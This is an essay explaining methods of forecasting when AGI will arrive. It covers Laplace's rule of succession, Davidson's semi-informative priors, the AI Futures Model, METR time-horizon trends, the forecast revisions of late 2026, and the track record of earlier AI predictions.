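The method starts from a problem posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Dividing sunrises by days gives 100 per cent, which is far too confident if you have watched for only three days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day and that, before the first day, every value of that chance is equally likely. The answer is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the same as adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the record before dividing. After three sunrises, this gives four in five.

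With AGI every year so far has been a failure, and Laplace's rule of succession becomes

*chance of success next year = 1 / (failed years + 2)*

Counting from 1957, AI research will have gone 70 years without producing AGI by the end of 2026. The rule then gives AGI a 1 in 72 chance of arriving in 2027 and about a 12 per cent chance over the next ten years, which doesn't look absurd. But the rule gives too high a probability when applied at the start. With no failures yet, the chance of success in the first year was one in two. The chance of ten failures in a row was 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, so under the rule the researchers at Dartmouth should have been 91 per cent sure of AGI within a decade, even though ambitious research hardly ever succeeds that fast.

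The probability also depends on how you divide up time, even when the facts about AI stay the same. If you count months instead of years, the chance of success in the first decade rises to 99 per cent, and if you count two-year periods, it falls to 83 per cent.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's approach but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The first-trial probability, *p*, is the chance, judged at the start of a research field, that its first unit of effort succeeds. The others are the definition of a trial, the date from which to count trials, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind. With one virtual success, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is

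*1 / (1/p + n)*

Laplace's rule is the special case where *p* is 1/2. Davidson's preferred value of *p* for a calendar year is 1/300. After 70 years without AGI, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 70), or 1/370. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 369/379. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent.

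| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Chance in 2027, after 70 failures | Chance in the ten years after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 1 in 120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 1 in 3,070 | 0.3% |

Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's yearly chance of AGI by a factor of 36, but cut Davidson's by only a fifth. Someone who already expected AGI to be hard has learned little from its absence so far. So people who give AGI a very low chance in the next decade cannot base that mainly on the long record of failure. Within this framework, they must have thought from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

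Virtual successes are imaginary successes that the forecaster adds before the real record begins. The more there are, the less the estimate falls below the original *p* after failures. If their number is *v*, the rule becomes 1/(1/*p* + *n*/*v*). Suppose *p* is 1/100 and a hundred years of research fail. The yearly chance then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson considers the fall to 1/1,100 too large and the fall to 1/110 too small, and prefers values of *v* between 0.5 and 1. The choice matters little here, since using 0.5 would lower the 2.6 per cent in the example to about 2.2.

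The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate if years are weighted by technical progress. With a *p* of 1/300, Davidson gets a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 if the count of failed years begins in 1956. If it begins in 5000 BC, on the assumption that people have been trying to automate their work since then, there are just over 7,000 failed years and the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. But a year in the Bronze Age saw much less technical progress than a year today. When he weights each year by its progress, the years before 1956 count as about 139 trials, and the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Starting in 2000, when a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain first cost under $1 billion, gives 4.8 per cent.

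### Where one in three hundred comes from

The forecast depends heavily on how the forecaster picks *p*. Davidson uses four reference classes, sets of past cases taken as similar enough to supply a base rate. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, the supplement on this class, lists successes, from the periodic table to the internet, that took an average of 78 years. Before any adjustment, that suggests a *p* between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson divides this by three to account for failed projects that the list leaves out, then lowers it further because AGI may be unusually ambitious or need several breakthroughs, and arrives at 1/300.

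The list is a weak basis for a probability. Some of its entries are not inventions. The steam entry runs from the first commercial engine in 1712 to 1860, when steam supplied 80 per cent of American power, so it mostly measures diffusion. Entries like this make research look slower than it was. The list also leaves out failures, which makes research look faster, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel.

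Another class consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson counts two such transformations, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. If the chance of another in a given year depends on how much technology advances that year, it was somewhere between 1/130 and 1/40 in 1957. AGI is only one form such a transformation could have taken, so *p* should be lower. He gets a similar ceiling of about 1/100 from the other transformative technologies that scientists are now pursuing, because if each had a much higher chance, we should expect more revolutions per decade than have ever occurred. For the last class, notable mathematical conjectures, AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. The data for this class are the best of the four, but Davidson considers them the least relevant.

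He settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably have lowered the estimate.

### Counting compute instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of a trial: a 1 per cent rise in total researcher-years so far, and a 1 per cent rise in the training compute of the largest model. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI will take. Under the first of these definitions, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts for as much as going from 100 to 200.

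Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Since 1.01 multiplied by itself about 160 times makes five, that is about 160 trials a year. If *p* stayed at 1/300, the framework would have given even odds of AGI within the first 299 trials, a mere twentyfold rise in compute. A smaller trial needs a smaller *p*, and Davidson finds it in three steps:

1. The number of researchers in a typical field grows by about 4 per cent a year. A 4 per cent rise in researchers therefore gets the *p* of an ordinary calendar year, 1/300.
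2. OpenAI found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. Davidson concludes that 1 per cent more research is worth about 5 per cent more compute, so a 20 per cent rise in compute also gets a *p* of 1/300.
3. A 20 per cent rise contains about 18 rises of 1 per cent. Each of these gets a *p* of about 1/5,500.

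Failures must also be counted in 1 per cent increases in compute. Davidson starts the count at the compute that one dollar would have bought in 1956. About 4,800 such increases separate that amount from the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025, the largest known training run. The next trial therefore has about a 1 in 10,300 chance of producing AGI. A year with 160 trials has a 1.5 per cent chance, nearly six times the 1 in 370 chance when each calendar year counts as one trial.

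Over ten years of fivefold growth a year, the chance is about 13 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent. But ten such years would multiply compute by almost ten million, which chip and power suppliers are unlikely to manage. On this definition, a shortage of chips directly delays AGI. If growth stopped at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size of run that Epoch AI judged feasible by 2030, the remaining trials would give a chance of only about 5.5 per cent.

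Davidson also sets *p* for compute by comparison with biology. One colleague estimated that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. Another estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed 10^41. A forecaster could pick either figure and assume a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run reaches it. Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime amount, so a forecaster who picked that figure now has many failures to account for.

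A variant treats evolution's total computation as a near-certain upper limit. It spreads 80 per cent of the probability evenly over the twenty tenfold steps between 10^21 FLOP, about two weeks of brain activity, and 10^41 FLOP, so each step starts with a 4 per cent chance. The other 20 per cent is kept for amounts beyond that. Each failure raises the chance of success at the next step because fewer steps remain, whereas in Davidson's main framework the chance per trial can only fall. At Grok 4's scale, the chance for the next tenfold increase has risen to about 5 per cent.

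### Davidson's estimate for 2036

The definition of a trial changes the result almost fourfold. These are Davidson's estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, made on the basis that nobody had built it by the end of 2020:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
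| All combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For 2100 the combined estimate is 20 per cent, with a range from 5 to 35. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reads Davidson's curve as reaching 10 per cent around 2044 and 50 per cent only after 2100. (That explainer gives the first-trial probability as 4 per cent, which is a slip. The 4 per cent is the calendar-year result for 2036, and a *p* that high would have meant even odds of AGI by about 1980.)

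To combine the definitions, Davidson gives each a starting weight of 30 per cent and keeps 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI cannot be built. He then reduces the weight on any version that made AGI by 2020 very likely. As a result, a more optimistic starting assumption can produce a lower final probability. Suppose a forecaster counts in calendar years and starts with a 20 per cent chance that AGI is impossible. With a *p* of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 per cent. With a *p* of 1/10, it is only 5.9 per cent, because 64 years without AGI would be so unlikely if AGI were possible that the weight on impossibility rises to 67 per cent.

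Some of the inputs are now out of date. Davidson calculated that five more years without AGI, which have now passed, would lower the combined estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent. Compute has also grown much faster than he allowed for. His cautious assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, with compute at a hundredth of its 2020 price. That is about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 4 had nearly reached by 2025. His central assumption was ten times larger, and present growth would reach it in about 2027. A rerun of the compute version today would have to include more failed trials than Davidson expected by now, and probably many more trials still to come before 2036.

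### Whether a first trial means anything

The framework gives the first year of research a higher chance of producing AGI than any year since. But nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because the computers were too slow and most of the methods in today's models did not exist.

Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic but thinks it hardly affects forecasts made decades later. He tested versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. The yearly chance then starts near zero, climbs for some decades and slowly declines. He adjusted each version to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25 per cent. With two achievements instead of one, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and with a hundred it rose to 6.9 per cent. The estimates rose because requiring more achievements moved probability from the early decades,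 which had already passed, to later ones.

That defence works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing. Suppose three are known to remain, they are independent, and none has been achieved in 64 years of work. Even Laplace's generous rule gives each only a 20 per cent chance of being achieved by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If one advance, such as a larger model, would deliver all three, the chance is 20 per cent again. The dispute is therefore about how many separate advances today's systems still need, which Davidson deliberately leaves out of his framework.

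Hindsight is another problem. Davidson chose a probability for 1956 knowing that the next 64 years had produced no AGI. Some of those at Dartmouth that year were much more hopeful. If knowing that no AGI had arrived made 1/300 seem sensible, lowering the probability for those same 64 years counts the evidence twice.

### Ignoring what AI can do

The person in isolation doesn't know what AI systems can do. Given the same growth in researchers and compute, the framework would produce the same forecast even if AI in 2026 still could not hold a conversation. Davidson lists this among its main weaknesses. When he wrote, he thought it made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. At the end of 2026, the evidence it leaves out includes models that write most of a leading company's code, and accounting for that evidence could well raise the figures.

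He intends the prior as a starting point, to be updated on other evidence. For example, the prior gives a 2.6 per cent probability of AGI in the next ten years. If you judge today's AI to be twenty times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away than if it is further off, the odds rise from about 1:37 to 20:37, a probability of 35 per cent. The factor of twenty is invented, but any forecaster has to choose some factor, and that choice can easily affect the result more than the whole historical record does.

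The framework is also too coarse to distinguish between some of the systems it is used to forecast. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it is harder to build than an automated coder, but a forecaster who can only place *p* somewhere between 1/1,000 and 1/100 has no principled way to assign them different values.

### Why the choice of trial remains open

Davidson fixed Laplace's problem with months and years by setting *p* so that the first 100 years have a 25 per cent chance of success, which gives practically the same forecast however finely those years are divided. The choice between years, researchers and compute still affects the forecast, because each implies a different view of what drives progress. If compute drives it, the recent boom has packed decades' worth of ordinary trials into a few years, but not if progress depends on ideas having time to mature. Davidson splits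 the weight evenly between the three, conceding that history does not settle which is right.

The choice has an even larger effect on the distant future. If the number of researchers stops growing, each further 1 per cent increase in accumulated research takes longer than the last. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows by 4.3 per cent a year until about 2100 and then stays level, which leaves a 45 per cent chance that AGI has not arrived after 150,000 years.

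### Asking experts how far there is to go

The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed Davidson's report, has used a simpler method that relies on evidence Davidson excludes. He asks AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their own field has covered, and assumes that progress will continue at the same rate. If they say 10 per cent in the last twenty years, the remaining 90 per cent would take another 180 years.

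Davidson accepts that extending a rate of progress is the better approach when progress can be measured, as with the number of transistors on a chip. But nobody agrees on how to measure progress towards AGI. Suppose the goal is a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, and AI began at one minute. A model with a five-hour horizon has covered 3 per cent of the distance if you count hours and 62 per cent if you count doublings. Two researchers who agree about everything the model can do could therefore disagree about how close it is to the goal.

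Even with an agreed scale, the method fails when the pace changes. Suppose researchers again report 10 per cent in twenty years, but each decade brings twice as much progress as the one before. The last two decades then contributed about 3.3 and 6.7 per cent, and the next three would contribute 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3 per cent, which is more than the 90 per cent that remains. AI would reach human level in just under 30 years, instead of the 180 it would take at a constant pace. If each decade instead brings half as much progress as the one before, all future progress adds up to another 3.3 per cent and AI never reaches human level. Researchers would have given Hanson the same answer in all three cases, so he would also need to ask them how much of the 10 per cent came in the second decade.

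## What forecasters expect at the end of 2026, and how earlier forecasts did

Hanson's method fails when the pace of progress changes, and AI that helps with AI research is an obvious reason for it to change. The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model estimates the size of that change by simulating a leading AI company as AI does more and more of the company's research.

### How the AI Futures Model works

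The simulation repeats a loop of five steps:

1. People and AI agents write code. The more effective compute has gone into the company's best AI, the more kinds of coding task the agents can do.
2. The company runs experiments. It needs both coding labour and experiment compute, so faster coding helps less and less if the supply of chips does not keep up.
3. Researchers learn from the results. How much they learn depends on research taste, and AI gradually supplies more of that too. The forecasters estimate that a top human researcher gets about four times as much out of the same experiments as a median one.
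4. The new knowledge makes algorithms more efficient, with diminishing returns.
5. The company trains a new model, using the better algorithms and any extra chips it has bought. The new model has more effective compute behind it, and the loop starts again.

The simulated company reaches the automated coder milestone when AI can do all the coding, and the superhuman AI researcher milestone when AI's research taste is good enough as well. Until August 2026, the company could use better algorithms immediately. Lifland and colleagues then added the time it takes to train a new model, which made a very sudden acceleration less likely.

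Nobody knows the right value for most of the inputs, so each forecaster chooses a range for every input. The computer then runs the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and the resulting dates form a timeline.

The automated coder's date depends heavily on how much effective compute full coding automation requires. In August the group's preferred way to estimate this was from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

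*months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

If AI had made programmers only 1.2 times as fast by August, roughly what METR measured in its February 2026 trial, the date would slip by just one year, to May 2029. A doubling time of about three and a half months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction for one unusually strong model, would bring the date forward to November 2027.

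Kokotajlo also made estimates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. He chose the inputs for all of them, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results before choosing them.

### The time-horizon trend

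METR's original paper found that the 50 per cent time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In April, the AI Futures Project shortened its estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland.

By then the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above that length were unreliable, so forecasters could no longer tell from the chart whether progress was speeding up.

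On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

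Models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Designing an evaluation is much closer to the work of a superhuman AI researcher than completing a long programming task is.

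Even among programming tasks, the horizon varies widely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, the horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's earlier suite. The author had expected it to be four times as long. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is perhaps a half or a third as long as on METR's suite, and the author did not think this gap was growing quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a far larger gap that is widening.

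Forecasting the automated coder from time horizons also requires a judgement about how long a horizon it needs. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years of work to one because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The 80 per cent horizon reached three hours that month (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.4 doublings longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach that length in early 2029. Kokotajlo's forecasts are earlier because he expects the doublings to speed up.

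### How the group's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research in the course of 2027. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A large part of the delay came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. During 2026 the medians for the automated coder came forward again:

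| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | No forecast |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | No forecast |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The ranges around the medians are very wide. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030.

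### The revision of 10 November

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts again. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, since the pace without AI would have reached 1.2 times its old level, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7. The same calculation for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, gives AI contributions of 1.2 and 2.1.

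Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was below 4 per cent even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Other close observers were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A speed-up of 1.7 also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

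Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, the forecasters all now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They wrote quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Several simpler calculations give similar dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

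| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use a small model by Tom Davidson in which AI improves its own software | Some time in 2027 |
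| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The two dates for research taste differ because one calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The two dates for the capabilities index differ because one assumes that staff reports are accurate and the other that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Most of the extrapolations leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make them too cautious.

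The six pieces of evidence in the table overlap, because much of it comes from one company, Anthropic, over one year. If Anthropic's staff overrate their tools, or if the company's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The February date is the hardest to interpret. It comes from the small minority of simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times, which treats METR's figure as exact. Suppose someone starts with the August model's 4 per cent probability that the speed-up is real, and thinks METR would report one this large 60 per cent of the time if it were real and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The probability would then rise to only 20 per cent, so most of the weight should stay on the slower simulations.

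The forecasters have good reason not to trust the August model that much, because METR's report was not the only sign of faster progress. But if the model was wrong about the past three months, its runs for the next three are doubtful too. If the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because this rules out many of the steepest histories. The forecasters tried to find out why the model missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

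Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He also asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

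### What other forecasters expect

Outside this group, forecast dates range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research examined that forecast and thought it unlikely to come true. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, forecasts when an AI will build its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI has a target date for an automated AI researcher, which reflects what the company hopes for more than what it expects.

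Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI. The easier kind requires one system to pass four tests, including an old Atari game and a Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a person in conversation. The tests for the harder kind include assembling a model car. Sarma and colleagues report that users' estimates for questions like these have fallen from about fifty years away to about five.

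| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown | Simulation, extrapolation and judgement |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Company statement |
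| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier form of general AI | August 2028 | Crowd of about 1,800 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder form, with robotics | October 2032 | Crowd of about 1,900 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About ten years away | Judgement |
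| Erdil, 2025 | AI that can do any remote job | About 2045 | Economic reasoning |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 (median) | Survey of AI researchers |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April to May 2026 | AGI by its definition | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Standing panel |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The institute's medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80 per cent chance. Including the other 20 per cent would push both dates later.

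The AI Impacts figure comes from a survey that researchers answered in 2023, although the journal article appeared in 2025. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and their median for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier, at 2116 instead of 2164. Shifts this large in one year suggest that researchers as a group were not very sure of either date.

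The sceptics doubt different things. Karpathy thinks today's agents lack several necessary abilities, such as remembering what they are told and building on it, and that each will take years to develop. Ege Erdil, who helped to estimate the returns to software research, expects automation to need far more compute and data from real work, so a burst of research inside one company would not be enough. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives no date for the present approach because he does not think language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

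### Why the dates are so far apart

Differences in definition account for some of the spread. Much the same crowd on Metaculus gives a date four years later for the harder question than for the easier one. Sarma and colleagues add that changing how a survey asks about the same milestone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

But definitions explain very little of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Top-expert-dominating AI has to match the best human experts, while the institute's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile, though at a limited price. The AI Futures Project gives its system roughly even odds of arriving before 2028 and the institute's experts forecast theirs for 2050, even though the more skilled system should arrive later.

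Some of the disagreement comes from timing, since the panel answered about six months before METR's report, and some comes from the condition about a deliberate slowdown. Neither seems likely to explain a difference of two decades.

Most of the gap must come from what each side expects after AI automates coding. Some forecasters expect AI researchers to quickly produce better AI researchers, so that a system that can do AI research will soon learn law and accounting as well. They therefore give nearly the same date for every milestone. Others expect experiments to remain slow, or expect that skill at research will not carry over to jobs with poor feedback. They spread the milestones widely, because each profession would then take its own years of work, and a definition that includes every profession can take decades longer to meet.

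Forecasters who share a model also disagree, so the loop is not the only open question. In August, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same simulation, milestone and condition, but their medians were 26 months apart. Sarma et al. observe that colleagues often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

The speed of adoption matters little to this comparison, because AGI as the institute defines it only has to be on sale. Slow adoption could delay its release only indirectly, by leaving developers with less revenue or less experience of real work. Adoption matters much more for forecasts of employment and growth.

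### Predictions made before 2012

AI has a long history of confident forecasts that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

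Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, and the data did not support it. AI Impacts later traced one of the paper's best-known findings, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so the paper is not evidence that expertise is useless for predicting AI.

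The bunching of forecasts at 15 to 25 years away is a stronger reason for doubt. Forecasters who had measured real progress should have predicted shorter waits as the date approached. Twenty years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is soon enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then.

Still, the record of failed predictions shows only that many people were too optimistic about AGI, not that people who predict it are too optimistic on average. AGI has not arrived by most people's definitions, so every prediction whose date has passed was too early. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI would take until 2040 may turn out to be right or too pessimistic, but their prediction can't yet be counted as a failure.

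### Eighteen months in which most forecasts were too slow

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress on questions with clear answers within a few years. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

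Todd compared forecasts from the following period with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but were also too slow. Some of the comparisons use his own forecasts for the institute's current panel, which he joined in August 2025 and where he was more optimistic than most:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
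|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
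| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem. OpenAI claimed a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed it, and doing so could take years, but Todd says AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. He had given the milestone a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

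Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also took low scores to mean little progress. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20, so a test on which AI scores almost nothing can be only a few doublings from 50 per cent.

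His comparison has a selection problem of its own. Many of the questions ran to the end of 2026, but he scored them in October. A forecast can be marked too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be marked too high until the deadline. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may prove too optimistic, was still open. An early count therefore includes a larger share of underestimates than a full one would. This can't explain a three-year miss on FrontierMath, but it might change the balance among the closer cases.

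### Company leaders and scenario writers

The leaders of AI companies erred in the other direction, predicting progress too early, though Todd thinks only by a little. He says readers would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Claude did come to write most of Anthropic's own code, but not until 2026.

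Larger claims have done worse. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years, and nearly everyone agrees that no such system existed by the end of April 2026. The date Anthropic predicted for "powerful AI" is close. Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but would have liked it to be more precise and to include intermediate predictions that people could check.

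*AI 2027* did include such predictions. In August the *AI 2027* team judged that the world had moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario, depending on which measures were counted. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

An average like this can hide large differences between individual predictions. In an earlier grading, AI's speed-up of software research, which drives the whole scenario, was 17 per cent of what the authors had predicted. By November they thought it was five months ahead of schedule. AI may really have caught up that quickly, but part of the change must come from how hard the speed-up is to measure. A forecast that relies on the speed-up will be as unstable as the estimates of it.

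### How far success on benchmarks carries over

The size of recent forecasting errors may not be a reliable guide for correcting the long forecasts. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to need about five years to reach 97 per cent on FrontierMath, and it came close in thirteen months, nearly five times as fast. If the expert panel's median forecast were too slow by a factor of five, AGI would take about five years from 2026 instead of 24, and would arrive in about 2031.

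Todd's table gives reason to doubt that calculation, which assumes that the panel will be as wrong about AGI as he was about a mathematics test. The errors were very large for tests with answers a computer can check, smaller for the use of AI at work, and absent for employment and growth. The milestones people care most about are closer to employment and growth than to such tests. Results on METR's tasks that call for judgement support the same conclusion, since models that can finish a week of programming could not design one useful evaluation.

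There were also fewer independent misses than it appears. The time horizon and the scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all rose quickly because the same models became better at reasoning and programming. A forecaster who misjudged that one trend would get all three wrong, so counting them separately overstates the evidence about the panel's accuracy. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

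The record of earlier forecasts is a reason to distrust confident predictions that a checkable task will remain beyond AI for ten years. It is also a reason not to dismiss the forecasts for an automated coder, because people have underestimated how quickly AI would progress at work like programming. It is much weaker evidence about AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which must also master professions where feedback is slow.

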